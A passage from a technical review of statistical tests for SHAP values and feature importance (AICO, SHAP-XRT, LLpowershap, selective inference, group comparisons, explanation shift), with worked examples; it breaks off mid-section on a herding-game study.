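Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026), in *AICO*, avoid that requirement by masking. They train a model, keep it fixed, and replace one feature in every test sample with a reference value, usually its average in the training data. For a sample with features $x$ and outcome $y$, the feature's effect is

$$\Delta = L\bigl(f(x^{\text{masked}}),\, y\bigr) - L\bigl(f(x),\, y\bigr)$$

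where $L$ is a measure of error, such as the squared error. Suppose the outcome is 10, and the model predicts 9 with the real value and 7 with the masked one. The squared error rises from 1 to 9, so the effect is 8. A negative effect means that the prediction was better without the real value.

The null hypothesis is that the median effect $M$ in the population is not positive:

$$H_0:\; M \le 0$$

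If the median is exactly zero, each effect is positive with probability one half, so the number of positive effects behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. With ten test samples, the chance of eight or more positive effects is 0.055, and the chance of nine or more is 0.011. An ordinary sign test at the 5% level therefore rejects the null hypothesis only when at least nine effects are positive, which gives it an error rate of 1.1%. AICO also rejects at random, with probability 0.89, when eight effects are positive, which raises the error rate to 5%. A researcher can avoid this random decision by reporting the p-value as a range, which is 0.011 to 0.055 for eight positive effects.

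The test assumes that the effects are independent draws from a continuous distribution with a single median, and that the model did not learn from the test samples. It makes no assumption about the type of model. The median effect also measures importance, and sorting the effects gives a confidence interval for it. With ten samples, the interval from the second smallest to the second largest effect covers the true median 98% of the time.

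A median can miss a feature that matters only occasionally. If a model uses rainfall only on the stormiest 10% of days, masking rainfall changes nothing on the other 90%. The median effect is therefore zero, so AICO does not find rainfall significant, however large its effect on the stormy days.

The result also depends on how the researcher masks. Masking one feature while the others keep their real values measures what it adds to them. The researcher can instead mask every feature and then restore one, to measure what it contributes alone. For $f = x_1x_2$, where both features average zero, restoring only one leaves the product at zero, so this second method gives no effect. In simulations by Giesecke and colleagues, the second method was more likely to miss features that acted mainly through such products.

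In those simulations, 12 of 19 features influenced the outcome. Over ten runs, each with half a million test samples, AICO found all 12 every time and never selected any of the other seven. Three competing tests also found all 12, but at the 5% level they made 2, 4 and 5 false selections out of a possible 70. Giesecke and colleagues treat this as an advantage for AICO, but a 5% error rate would produce 3.5 false selections on average, so the competitors performed roughly as designed. AICO's clearer advantage is speed, because it needs neither retraining nor a model of how the features depend on one another.

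Effects are hard to detect in small test sets, such as the 144 samples from the Dutch test year. If masking makes 55% of predictions worse, about 850 test samples give a 90% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. If it makes 51% worse, the same chance requires about 21,000. Rare outcomes can make detection even harder. In a simulation where about 10% of samples were positive, AICO with 1,000 test samples found one of the weaker features in three of ten runs and another in none.

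A mask can cover several inputs at once, so it can cover a feature's whole series in a sequence model. Giesecke and colleagues also tested a sequence model of how borrowers handle their mortgages and found that mortgage rates and summaries of a loan's past states were significant.

### Testing a single prediction: SHAP-XRT

AICO gives one answer for a whole test set. Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, adapt the conditional randomization test to a single sample and to the steps of the Shapley formula. They ask whether adding feature $j$ to a coalition $C$ changes the model's output, for example whether a patient's age affects the prediction once blood pressure and weight are known. Let $\tilde X_C$ be a random sample that keeps the patient's values for the features in $C$ and draws the rest from their distribution given those values. The null hypothesis is that fixing feature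 $j$ as well makes no difference to the distribution of the output:

$$H_0:\; f(\tilde X_{C \cup \{j\}}) \overset{d}{=} f(\tilde X_C)$$

To test this, the researcher draws $L$ samples with age, blood pressure and weight all fixed, and computes the mean prediction. The researcher then draws $L$ samples with only blood pressure and weight fixed, computes their mean prediction, and repeats this $K$ times. To get the p-value, the researcher counts how many of these $K$ means are at least as large as the first, adds one, and divides by $K + 1$. A small p-value indicates that age raises the prediction. Like the original test, this one requires the conditional distribution of the features.

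The test is related to SHAP values because the average difference between the two outputs,

$$\gamma = E\bigl[f(\tilde X_{C \cup \{j\}}) - f(\tilde X_C)\bigr],$$

is exactly the term that coalition $C$ contributes to the Shapley formula, before weighting. Suppose the outputs are probabilities and $L = 1$. The first output can exceed the second by at most 1, so $\gamma$ cannot be greater than the probability that the first is larger. The second is therefore at least as large as the first with probability $1 - \gamma$ or less, and the expected p-value satisfies

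$$E[p] \le 1 - \frac{K}{K+1}\,\gamma$$

This is a weak guarantee. With many draws, a contribution of 0.3 ensures only that the expected p-value is at most about 0.7, and the contribution must exceed 0.95 to bring the bound below 0.05. If the contribution $\gamma$ is negative, the expected p-value is at least about $\gamma^2$, or 0.25 for a contribution of −0.5.

Teneggi and colleagues also combine the tests for all coalitions. The combined null hypothesis is that the feature makes no difference in any coalition, and the combined p-value is twice the average of the separate p-values, weighted as in the Shapley formula. The expected value of this p-value is at most $2\bigl(1 - \frac{K}{K+1}\phi_j\bigr)$, so the feature would need a SHAP value of about 0.975 to guarantee an expected p-value of 0.05. In the shellfish study, even the model's average prediction for contaminated samples was 0.58.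 For realistic SHAP values, the bounds are too loose to show whether a p-value is small, so the researcher has to run the test itself.

The p-value also depends on computing time. With unlimited $L$, it takes its smallest possible value, $1/(K+1)$, whenever $\gamma$ is positive. This is correct, because the null hypothesis is then false, but a contribution of 0.001 gets the same p-value as one of 0.5. For a single prediction, the SHAP value can be more informative than the p-value.

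### Comparison with noise features

Another way to decide whether a feature matters is to compare it with random numbers. *LLpowershap* (Madakkatel and Hyppönen, 2024) builds on an earlier method called powershap, which adds a column of random numbers to the data, trains the model and computes every feature's mean absolute SHAP value on validation data. Powershap repeats this with new random numbers and a new split of the data. The null hypothesis is that the feature is no more important to the model than the random column. The p-value is approximately the fraction of runs in which the random column's mean absolute SHAP value is higher than the feature's average over all runs.

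LLpowershap makes the comparison stricter. It adds five noise columns with different distributions and keeps only the highest of their scores in each run. It also computes SHAP values for the model's error instead of its prediction, on data that the model has not seen, so a high score means that the feature made predictions more accurate. A one-sided Mann-Whitney U test then compares the feature's scores $S_j$ with the noise scores across runs:

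$$H_0:\; S_j \overset{d}{=} S_{\text{noise}}$$

In simulations with 5,000 samples and 500 features, LLpowershap selected 0.9 noise features on average, compared with 3.9 for powershap. The two found similar numbers of informative features, although LLpowershap found somewhat fewer when at least half of the 500 features were informative.

Unlike the U test in the shellfish study, this one compares the feature with noise, and each observation is a training run instead of a sample. A significant result means that the feature is useful to the model, but not that its SHAP values differ between contaminated and clean samples.

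The p-value is also hard to interpret. LLpowershap starts with 20 runs, and if every feature score exceeds every noise score, an exact test gives a p-value of about 1 in 138 billion. But all 20 runs use the same dataset. A feature that happens to correlate with the outcome in that dataset can repeatedly score higher than newly generated noise, and more runs make the p-value smaller without adding data. The U test also treats the two scores from each run as independent, although they are paired. The same problem affects CLE-SH's comparison of adjacent features.

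In *XAItest*, Fievet and Hergalant use a simulated feature to set a threshold for SHAP importance. Their R package gives this feature a chosen p-value, such as 0.045, in a conventional test against the outcome. The lowest SHAP importance among the features that pass the conventional test then becomes the threshold for all features. This helps readers relate SHAP importance to p-values, but it does not test a null hypothesis about SHAP values. Another simulated feature with the same p-value could produce a different threshold.

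### Testing features that SHAP has selected

Researchers often use SHAP values to choose a few features and then test whether those features are associated with the outcome. If the model was trained on the same outcomes, the p-values will be too small. Suppose 20 independent features are noise, and the model gives the largest SHAP values to the one that happens to follow the outcome most closely. That feature will have a p-value below 0.05 whenever any of the 20 does, which happens $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, of the time instead of 5%.

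Selecting features on one half of the data and testing them on the other solves this but leaves less data for each step. Selective inference can use all the data for both steps because it compares the result only with results from datasets that would have led to the same selection. Suppose a researcher tests a feature only if its z-score exceeds 1.5, and the observed z-score is 2. The ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.023. But if the feature has no effect, 34% of the z-scores above 1.5 are also above 2, so the selective p-value is 0.34. *Statistical Test for Feature Selection Pipelines by Selective Inference* (Shiraishi, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to analyses with several selection steps.

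Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-test*, apply it to SHAP values in three steps:

1. Rank the features by mean absolute SHAP value and keep the top ones.
2. Fit a linear regression to the model's predictions, using a method such as the lasso, which drops features with weak coefficients.
3. Test each remaining coefficient against a normal distribution, cut off to the range that would have led to the same selection in step 2.

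The null hypothesis is $H_0: \beta_j = 0$, meaning that the feature has no linear effect on the model's predictions given the other selected features. In an example with air-quality data, nitrogen dioxide had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.060, high enough to be one of the five selected features, but its coefficient had a p-value of 0.12. The other four coefficients had p-values that rounded to zero.

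The correction covers the second step but treats the SHAP ranking as fixed, which is hard to justify because efficiency ties the SHAP values to the predictions that the regression then explains. The method also treats the gap between the predictions and a straight line as random noise, although a trained model always gives the same output for the same input. For a model $f = x^2$ with $x$ spread evenly around zero, the linear coefficient is zero even though the SHAP values are large. In their experiments, Kim, Choi and colleagues avoided the selection problem by selecting features on one half of the training data and running ordinary t-tests on the other. Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) report in *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* that a later revision of the method no longer guarantees p-values that account for selection.

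Their own method does account for a Shapley ranking, but the ranking uses reductions in error instead of SHAP values. For every coalition $S$, they fit one regression with the features in $S$ and another with feature $j$ added. The fall in the regression's penalised error, $\Delta_{j|S}$, is the feature's contribution to that coalition, and the usual Shapley weights combine the contributions into a score:

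$$T_j = \sum_S w_S\,\Delta_{j|S}$$

They select the features with the highest scores. For each one, the null hypothesis is $H_0: T_j(\mu) = 0$, where $\mu$ is the outcomes without noise. The coalitions now include only selected features. Adding a feature never increases the penalised error, so the null hypothesis holds only if adding the feature doesn't reduce that error in any coalition.

To compute the p-value, Shida and colleagues isolate the part of the outcome data that can affect the feature's score. They vary the size of this part, keep everything else fixed, and find the sizes for which the procedure would have selected the same features and regression penalty. The p-value is the probability under the null hypothesis that the size is at least as large as the one observed, given that it is one of those sizes.

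In simulations with pure noise, the new test's error rate stayed near 5%, while a test that ignored the selection had an error rate above 5%. A Bonferroni correction is also valid, but it multiplies each p-value by 1,530 when two features are selected from ten with 17 possible penalties. With samples of 40 observations, the new test rejected the null hypothesis more often than Bonferroni on all eight real datasets. On one of them, it rejected in 44% of samples, compared with 15% for Bonferroni.

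The guarantee requires independent, normally distributed noise with a known variance, and regression functions chosen before seeing the outcomes. The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, so the method is practical only for a small number of features. It also applies only to the regressions it fits itself, not to an existing LSTM.

### A feature that duplicates another

These null hypotheses can lead to opposite conclusions about the same feature. Suppose $X_1$ has a standard normal distribution, the outcome is $X_1$ plus standard normal noise, and $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$. The model $f = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ predicts as well as any model can. The marginal SHAP value of $X_2$ is $0.5x_2$, and both features have a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.40. A U test on SHAP values would give the two features identical p-values, even though a model trained without $X_2$ would predict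 just as well.

| Test | Null hypothesis for the copy | True or false? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional randomization | It adds no information about the outcome to that in the original | True |
| AICO | Masking it does not make the typical prediction worse | False |
| SHAP-XRT, with the original known | It does not change the model's output | True |
| SHAP-XRT, with nothing else known | It does not change the model's output | False |
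| LLpowershap | It scores no higher than noise | False |
| φ-test | Its linear coefficient is zero | Undefined if both features remain |
| Loss reduction, with both features selected | It reduces the error in no coalition | False |

AICO can detect the copy's effect even though the original keeps its real value when the copy is masked. The model takes half its signal from each feature and does not adjust when one is missing. Masking the copy therefore changes the prediction from $x_1$ to $0.5x_1$, which increases the error for about 58% of samples. At that rate, about 350 test samples would give a 90% chance of a significant result. AICO thus measures whether the trained model uses a feature, even if another feature could replace it.

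The model $f = x_1$ makes the same predictions but gives the copy a SHAP value and an AICO effect of zero in every sample. Which model a researcher gets can depend on the software. Madakkatel and Hyppönen note that XGBoost uses only one of several perfectly correlated features, while CatBoost, a similar algorithm, spreads importance across all of them. The method of Whitehouse and colleagues for mean absolute SHAP values does not resolve this ambiguity, because exact copies violate its assumptions.

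Zheng and Raskutti (2026) argue in *MinShap* that Shapley values are not naturally suited to selecting features, because they tend to include a feature's indirect effects through other features as well as its direct effect. A conditional test removes the indirect effects but can miss features that matter. If one feature is a copy of another, neither adds anything once the other is included, so neither is significant, although the model needs one of them. The test might likewise dismiss both sunrise and sunset time in the shellfish study, even if day length mattered. Testing the two as a group would avoid this.

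Shida and colleagues show that when their method selects just two correlated features, both can have the same null hypothesis, even if the features aren't exact copies. A significant result then cannot show which of the two matters.

The appropriate null hypothesis depends on the decision. A laboratory that wants to stop measuring one of two features needs a conditional test, which assesses whether the other feature can replace it. An engineer who wants to know what happens if a sensor fails tomorrow needs AICO, because nobody will have retrained the model by then.

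### Comparing two groups

Supporters of testing SHAP values directly can reply that none of these tests compares two groups. A feature can matter overall and still work the same way in patients who relapsed and patients who did not.

Running AICO separately in each group does not test whether the groups differ. Suppose masking a feature makes the prediction worse for 62 of 100 patients in group A and 56 of 100 in group B. The one-sided p-values are 0.01 and 0.14, so the feature is significant only in A. But the difference between 62% and 56% has a p-value of 0.39, so the data provide little evidence that the groups differ.

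AICO computes an effect for each test sample, so its effects could support a proper comparison between groups. Giesecke and colleagues neither propose nor test this extension of their method. The researcher would compute the effect $\Delta$ for every test sample, divide the samples into groups and compare the groups' effects with a Brunner-Munzel test. The null hypothesis would be that the effects have a probability of superiority of 0.5, or $H_0: \theta = 0.5$.

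The fixed-model argument also applies to these effects, because the reference value is fixed before the test. The comparison would show whether the feature improves predictions more in one group than in the other. SHAP values cannot show this because their calculation doesn't use the outcome. If a feature raises the predicted risk by 0.1 for everyone, and this brings predictions closer to the truth in group A but further from it in group B, its SHAP values can be the same in both groups, while its effects are positive in A and negative in B.

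The extension suits groups such as regions or hospitals better than groups defined by the outcome. Suppose the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true outcome. In a contaminated sample, the feature raises the predicted probability of contamination from 0.50 to 0.60, an effect of 0.18. In a clean sample, it lowers that probability from 0.10 to 0.05, an effect of 0.05. On the log-odds scale, however, the feature moves the second prediction almost twice as far as the first. A test could therefore find larger effects in contaminated samples simply because the model is less certain about them.

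The reference value can also make the effects of masking differ between groups, even if the model applies the same rule to both. If the feature's values in group A are close to the overall average and those in group B are far from it, masking changes the inputs much more in B.

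## Does a significant difference come from the model or from its inputs?

SHAP values, like the effects of masking, can differ between two groups even if the model applies the same rule to both. With one trained model and one background, each sample's SHAP values are a fixed function of its inputs, so their distribution can differ between the groups only if the joint distribution of the inputs does. A significant difference is therefore evidence that the inputs differ in a way that affects the model's output. In some models, a U test on the feature itself would give the same p-value.

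### When the test repeats one on the feature itself

An additive model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_j g_j(x_j)$$

Linear regression has this form, and so do boosted trees that each split on a single feature. When feature $j$ joins a coalition, its own term changes from its background value to $g_j(x_j)$, and no other term changes. The contribution is the same for every coalition, so the marginal SHAP value is

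$$\phi_j(x) = g_j(x_j) - E[g_j(X_j)]$$

where the expectation is an average over the background and is the same for every sample. If $g_j$ is strictly increasing, the SHAP values have the same order as the feature's values, and U is the same for both. If $g_j$ is strictly decreasing, the order reverses and U becomes $mn - U$, which is equally far from its expected value of $mn/2$. Either way, the two-sided p-value is the same as for the raw feature.

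Suppose a linear model uses water temperature, and the background averages 16°C:

| Values tested | Group A | Group B | U | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 14, 17, 19, 22 | 10, 12, 16, 18 | 13 | 0.20 |
| SHAP values, coefficient 0.02 | −0.04, 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 | −0.12, −0.08, 0, 0.04 | 13 | 0.20 |
| SHAP values, coefficient −0.02 | 0.04, −0.02, −0.06, −0.12 | 0.12, 0.08, 0, −0.04 | 3 | 0.20 |
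| Absolute SHAP values, either coefficient | 0.04, 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 | 0.12, 0.08, 0, 0.04 | 8 | 1 |

The p-value for the signed values would also be 0.20 if the coefficient were 0.000002, so it doesn't indicate how strongly the model relies on temperature. The size of the difference does depend on how strongly the model relies on temperature. Group A is 4°C warmer on average, so with a coefficient of 0.02 its mean SHAP value is 0.08 higher.

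Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, proves that if the trees treat a feature additively, plotting its SHAP values against its values gives its partial dependence plot, shifted up or down by a constant. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction at each value of the feature. Because trees fit curves in steps, several feature values can share one SHAP value, and these ties can make the two p-values differ slightly.

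The same reasoning applies to a linear sequence model. If the model multiplies a feature's value at step $t$ by a weight $w_t$, the feature's signed total is

$$\sum_t w_t x_t - \sum_t w_t E[X_t]$$

The second sum is constant, so a U test on signed totals is a U test on a weighted sum of the inputs. With equal weights, the test compares the groups' average temperatures. With weights of −0.01, 0 and 0.01 over three days, it compares how much the temperature rose between the first day and the last. Suppose samples in group A have temperatures of 14, 16 and 18°C, those in group B have 18, 16 and 14°C, and the background average is the same on all three days. Both groups average 16°C, but their signed totals are 0.04 and −0.04.

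Here the model contributes something, because training set the weights. But the finding is still about the inputs, and "the water was warming" is easier to understand than a difference in SHAP values. An LSTM is not linear, so its SHAP totals may not follow any fixed weighted sum. A researcher can check how closely they track a simple summary of the series, such as its average, by computing the rank correlation between the two. If the correlation is close to 1 or −1, the SHAP test adds little to a test on that summary.

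### Absolute values and interactions

Taking absolute values breaks the equivalence with the raw feature. In the table, the absolute values measure distance from the background average of 16°C, which is 2, 1, 3 and 6 degrees in group A and 6, 4, 0 and 2 degrees in group B. U is then 8, half the number of pairs, so the difference between the groups disappears. The equivalence also fails if $g_j$ is not monotone, for example when both very cold and very warm water raise the predicted risk. But in an additive model the SHAP value still depends only on that one feature, so a test on a transformed version of the feature would give the same result.

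Interactions make a feature's SHAP value depend on other features too. For $f = x_1x_2$, if both features average zero in the background and are uncorrelated there, the marginal SHAP value of each is $x_1x_2/2$. The two groups can then have identical distributions of $x_1$ and of $x_2$ but different SHAP values if the features are correlated in only one group.

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with 50,000 samples per group. Both features had a standard normal distribution in each group, but their correlation was 0 in one group and 0.2 in the other. The researchers trained boosted trees to predict the product of the two features, then compared the groups with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests. The p-values were 0.33 and 0.60 for the raw features and below $10^{-147}$ for their SHAP values. With a correlation of 0.2, the product is positive in 56% of samples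 instead of 50%. The model was the same for both groups, so the difference again came from the inputs. A test on the product could also find it, but tests on one raw feature at a time could not, because only the correlation differed.

The paper also describes a shift in SHAP values for a linear model when only the correlation between features changes. The shift requires a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations. Under marginal SHAP, each feature's SHAP value in a linear model depends only on that feature, so the value's distribution would stay the same.

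### Differences that have to exist

By efficiency, the differences between two groups' mean SHAP values add up to the difference between their mean predictions, because the shared baseline cancels:

$$\sum_j \bigl(\bar\phi_j^A - \bar\phi_j^B\bigr) = \bar f^A - \bar f^B$$

Researchers often define the groups by the outcome. A model that predicts the outcome well gives the two groups different predictions, so some features must have different mean SHAP values. Suppose the average prediction is 0.58 for contaminated samples, as in the shellfish study, and 0.10 for clean ones. The differences in mean SHAP values must add up to 0.48, so if there are six features, at least one must differ by 0.08 or more. The model's accuracy on held-out samples has already ruled out the possibility that no feature differs, so the remaining question is which features account for the gap.

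Two groups can have equal mean predictions but different SHAP values. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial in the SHAP documentation, simulates a credit model for 10,000 men and women. In one version, incomplete job histories raise the predicted risk for women, while missing records of women's defaults lower it. The average predictions for men and women do not measurably differ, but the SHAP values of two features clearly differ, in opposite directions.

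Another version lowers women's reported incomes by random amounts of up to 30,000. The model then predicts a higher average risk for women, and the SHAP values of reported income account for the gap. The tutorial warns that SHAP values alone cannot distinguish this reporting error from a real difference in income. Each tree in the model has a single split, so the model is additive and the SHAP values mainly reflect the difference in reported income, converted to the scale of predicted risk.

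Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, apply a similar decomposition to rates, such as the share of each group that a classifier accepts. They divide the overall rate between the groups with the Shapley formula, then divide each group's part between the features. Their test of whether the two groups' parts are equal uses

$$Z = \frac{2\hat p_1 - 2\hat p_2}{\sqrt{4\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

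where $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ are the two acceptance rates, $\hat p$ is the pooled rate, and the factors of 2 come from a baseline rate of 0.5. These factors cancel, which leaves the ordinary z-test for two proportions. The Shapley formula adds information only at the next stage, where the researchers test whether each feature contributes equally to both groups. In US census data, age, working hours and marital status contributed to the gap between men and women in predicted income.

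Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also explain why the contributions within each group matter as well as their difference. For example, one feature might add 0.10 to men's acceptance rate and 0.04 to women's, while another adds 0.03 for men and subtracts 0.03 for women. Both features widen the gap by 0.06, but removing the influence of the first would lower the rate for everyone, while removing the influence of the second would raise it for women.

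### Grouping by the feature itself

A comparison is circular if the researcher defines the groups by the feature under test. Suppose a linear model includes sex with a coefficient of 0.001, and half the background samples are men. Every man then has a SHAP value of 0.0005 for sex, and every woman has −0.0005. The model barely uses sex, but with 50 men and 50 women the U test gives a p-value below $10^{-20}$, and any other nonzero coefficient would also give a significant result.

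The same happens if a researcher compares the SHAP values of temperature between warm and cold samples. Nearly the same happens if the groups are closely related to the feature, such as summer and winter samples when the feature is day length. The p-value is not useful in these comparisons, but the size of the difference still can be, since 0.001 is how much the model's output changes with sex.

A SHAP value of zero for sex would not show that the model treats men and women alike. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a feature $X_1$ that is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. The protected feature, which defines the groups, is $X_1^2$, and the model uses only $X_1$. The protected feature has a SHAP value of zero in every sample, under both marginal and conditional SHAP. Yet the predictions in one group are spread twice as widely as those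 in the other. An auditor therefore has to compare the SHAP values of the other features between groups too.

### One model or two

So far, one model has produced the SHAP values for both groups, as in the shellfish and Alzheimer's studies. Researchers also compare different models, which changes what a difference can mean:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What can cause a difference |
|---|---|---|
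| One model on two groups | The model | The inputs |
| Two models on the same samples | The inputs | The models |
| Two models on two groups | Neither | The inputs, the models or both |

Applying two models to the same samples gives paired SHAP values, and a signed-rank test can detect very small differences between them. If two linear models share a background and have coefficients of 0.10 and 0.11, the second has the larger absolute SHAP value in every sample whose feature differs from the background average. With 20 such samples, the p-value is about 0.000002. The result shows that the fitted models differ, but two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points may also differ. To attribute the difference to the training data, a researcher would have to train several models on each dataset and check whether SHAP values differ more between models trained on different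 datasets than between models trained on the same one.

Comparing two models on two groups leaves the cause open. Suppose model A has a coefficient of 2 and model B a coefficient of 1. The feature averages 3 in group A and 1 in group B, and the shared background averages 0. Running each model on both groups gives these mean SHAP values:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 2 |
| Model B | 3 | 1 |

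Running each model only on its own group gives mean SHAP values of 6 and 1, a gap of 5. Starting from model A on group A, changing the group first attributes 4 of that gap to the inputs and 1 to the models, while changing the model first attributes 2 to the inputs and 3 to the models. Averaging the two orders attributes 3 to the inputs and 2 to the models, but this requires the values for all four combinations of model and group. The gap also depends on the background data. If each model used its own group as background, both mean SHAP values would be zero and there would be no gap, even though the models and the inputs both differ.

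A study of RNA illustrates the problem. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation and development of deep neural networks for RNA 5-Methyluridine classifications*, trained a network that combines convolutional layers with an LSTM. It reads 41 letters of RNA and predicts whether the middle one carries a particular chemical modification. They trained separate copies on data from two sequencing techniques, miCLIP-Seq and FICC-Seq, and on data from two cell types, HEK293 and HAP1, then tested each copy on the other dataset in its pair:

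| Training data | Test data | Share of modified sites found (mature messenger RNA) |
|---|---|---|
| miCLIP-Seq | FICC-Seq | 89% |
| FICC-Seq | miCLIP-Seq | 48% |
| HEK293 | HAP1 | 94% |
| HAP1 | HEK293 | 45% |

Yu and colleagues compared SHAP values between the datasets to explain the imbalance. Letters near the middle mattered most for FICC-Seq and HAP1, while letters at many positions contributed for miCLIP-Seq and HEK293. They call the distributions "significantly different" but report no test. Even a tiny p-value would not have shown whether the sequences differed or the networks had learned different rules from them. The networks had already made predictions for each other's datasets, so computing SHAP values for those predictions would fill in the missing cells of the table.

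### Testing all the SHAP values together

Instead of testing one feature at a time, a researcher can check whether a classifier can identify a sample's group from all its SHAP values. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan and colleagues use this method to check whether new data affect a trained model differently from the data it was built on:

1. Compute SHAP values for held-out samples from the original data and for the new samples.
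2. Train a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to predict from the SHAP values which dataset a sample belongs to.
3. Measure the classifier's AUC on samples it has not seen. If the SHAP values have the same distribution in both datasets, the expected AUC is 0.5.

The AUC is the probability of superiority for the classifier's scores, so this amounts to a rank test on one combination of all the SHAP values. It gives a single p-value instead of one for each feature, and the classifier's coefficients indicate which features differ. *Beyond Demographic Parity* adapts the method to social groups and leaves out the protected feature's SHAP value, which avoids the circular comparison.

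An AUC near 0.5 does not prove that the distributions are the same. Logistic regression separates the groups using a weighted sum of SHAP values that is higher in one group. If the values are symmetric around the same centre but more spread out in one group, the AUC will still be near 0.5.

The method does not detect shifts in features that have no effect on the model's output. In one simulation, Mougan and colleagues shifted a feature that had no influence on the outcome. A test on the raw feature detected the shift, while tests on the SHAP values and the predictions did not. In another simulation, the model was $f = x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1$ between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. Swapping the two ranges left the distribution of predictions unchanged, but the first feature's SHAP values rose by 1 and the second's fell by 1.

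They also trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. The SHAP values for California in 2018 differed least from those for held-out Californian data from 2014, and the values for Puerto Rico differed most. Citizenship status was the main reason for the difference in Puerto Rico.

Such a result does not show whether the model's rule still fits. If citizenship had a different relationship with travel time in Puerto Rico, the SHAP values would not show it, because their calculation does not use the actual outcomes. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect such a change.

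### Testing the inputs directly

A test on the inputs is easier to interpret than a test on SHAP values when the claim is about the inputs. In *SpeechDETECT*, Zolnoori, Esmaeili and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise cognitive impairment from recordings of people describing a picture. They used SHAP values to choose one influential feature from each of eight aspects of speech, then ran U tests on the raw values of those features.

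The tests compared people whom the network had classified correctly with people whom it had misclassified. The network detected 28 impaired people and missed six. These two groups differed in jitter, or small variations in pitch (p = 0.01), a measure of the sound spectrum (p = 0.0001) and a measure of rhythm (p = 0.001). Some difference was inevitable, because a threshold on the prediction separates the two groups, and the prediction depends on the inputs. The tests help to identify which inputs differ, and the result describes how people speak rather than how the network scores them.

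Zolnoori and colleagues ran 32 such tests with a significance threshold of 0.1, which would produce about three false positives if no feature differed. They reported six significant results. The spectrum and rhythm measures for the missed patients would remain significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction for 32 tests. They also reported no significant differences between the missed patients and healthy people whom the network classified correctly, although the p-value for the spectrum measure in their table is 0.06, below their threshold. With six people in one group, the tests could easily miss a substantial difference.

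Testing one input at a time can miss differences in how inputs vary together. The maximum mean discrepancy measures the distance between two whole distributions. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) uses the Shapley formula to divide this distance between the features. In a simulation with 20 features, the ten whose distributions differed between the groups received positive shares, and the other ten, which had the same distribution in both groups, received negative shares. The method uses no predictive model, so the shares describe only the data. They help to locate a difference but do not test each feature for significance.

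*Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for images. The researchers use a neural network to convert each image into a list of numbers, measure the distance between the two groups' average lists, and compute a p-value by shuffling the group labels. To see how much each image affects the distance, they remove one at a time and recalculate it. They also trace the distance back through the network to highlight the image regions that contribute most. The network's training still determines which differences the test can detect, but the groups do not have to correspond to anything the network predicts.

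### Comparing SHAP values at equal feature values

To test whether the model responds differently to the same value of a feature, such as temperature, in the two groups, a researcher can pair each sample in group A with a sample in group B that has nearly the same temperature, then compare the SHAP values of temperature within pairs. In an additive model, samples with the same temperature have the same SHAP value for it. A consistent difference within exact matches therefore shows that temperature interacts with another feature in the model.

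Suppose each degree raises the predicted risk by 0.02 in salty water and by 0.01 in fresh water. Half the background samples come from salty water, and temperature and salinity are unrelated across the background samples. At 4°C above average, the SHAP value of temperature is 0.07 in salty water and 0.05 in fresh water, but the four extra degrees raise the prediction by 0.08 and 0.04. The Shapley formula assigns half of the interaction effect to temperature and half to salinity, so the SHAP values of temperature differ between the two groups by only half as much as the model's responses to temperature do.

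The inputs used for matching determine what the comparison tests. If samples are matched on temperature alone, salinity can still cause a difference between the groups. Matching exactly on every input removes all differences, because the same inputs always give the same SHAP values. If group membership is itself an input, matching on all the others isolates its effect on how the model uses temperature.

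Another option is to plot SHAP values against feature values separately for each group and check whether the curves coincide. Comparing correlations between features and SHAP values, as in the Alzheimer's study, is a rougher version of this check because two straight lines with different slopes can have the same correlation.

Both approaches need groups that overlap. If all contaminated samples come from water between 18 and 22°C and all clean ones from water between 5 and 12°C, there are no pairs to compare. If the overlap is partial, the result applies only to the temperatures that both groups share. Imperfect matches can also create a difference. With a coefficient of 0.02, a gap of 0.5°C within a pair changes the SHAP value by 0.01, and if the sample from group A is always warmer, that difference will be significant in a signed-rank test with enough pairs.

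## What counts as an independent observation?

A U test or signed-rank test treats every value as separate evidence, so its p-value depends on what the researcher counts as one observation. In a table with one row per patient, an observation is usually a patient. The choice is less clear for sequence data. A ten-minute recording sampled 25 times a second has 15,000 time steps, and a model that reads one second at a time can make predictions for almost 15,000 overlapping windows. Successive windows share 24 of their 25 steps, so their SHAP values are usually almost identical. Even windows that don't overlap come from the same person on the same day, so they may not be independent either.

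Holding the model fixed does not make dependent inputs independent, so the researcher has to identify the independent unit, such as a person, site or season, and count those units rather than windows.

### Experts and novices in a herding game

Auletta, Kallen and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and understanding human action decisions during skillful joint-action*, used LSTMs in an early comparison of SHAP values between groups. Pairs of players at a large touch screen steered two virtual herders to drive four wandering cows into a central area. The data came from 48 successful trials by three expert pairs and 40 by ten novice pairs.

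The LSTM received one second of play at a time, as 25 steps of 48 features such as distances, speeds and directions of motion. It predicted which cow, if any, a player would be herding 640 or 1,280 milliseconds later. Players took an average of about half a second to move from one cow to the next, so many of these predictions came before a player visibly changed course.

Auletta and colleagues trained separate networks on experts and novices, then tested each network on both groups:

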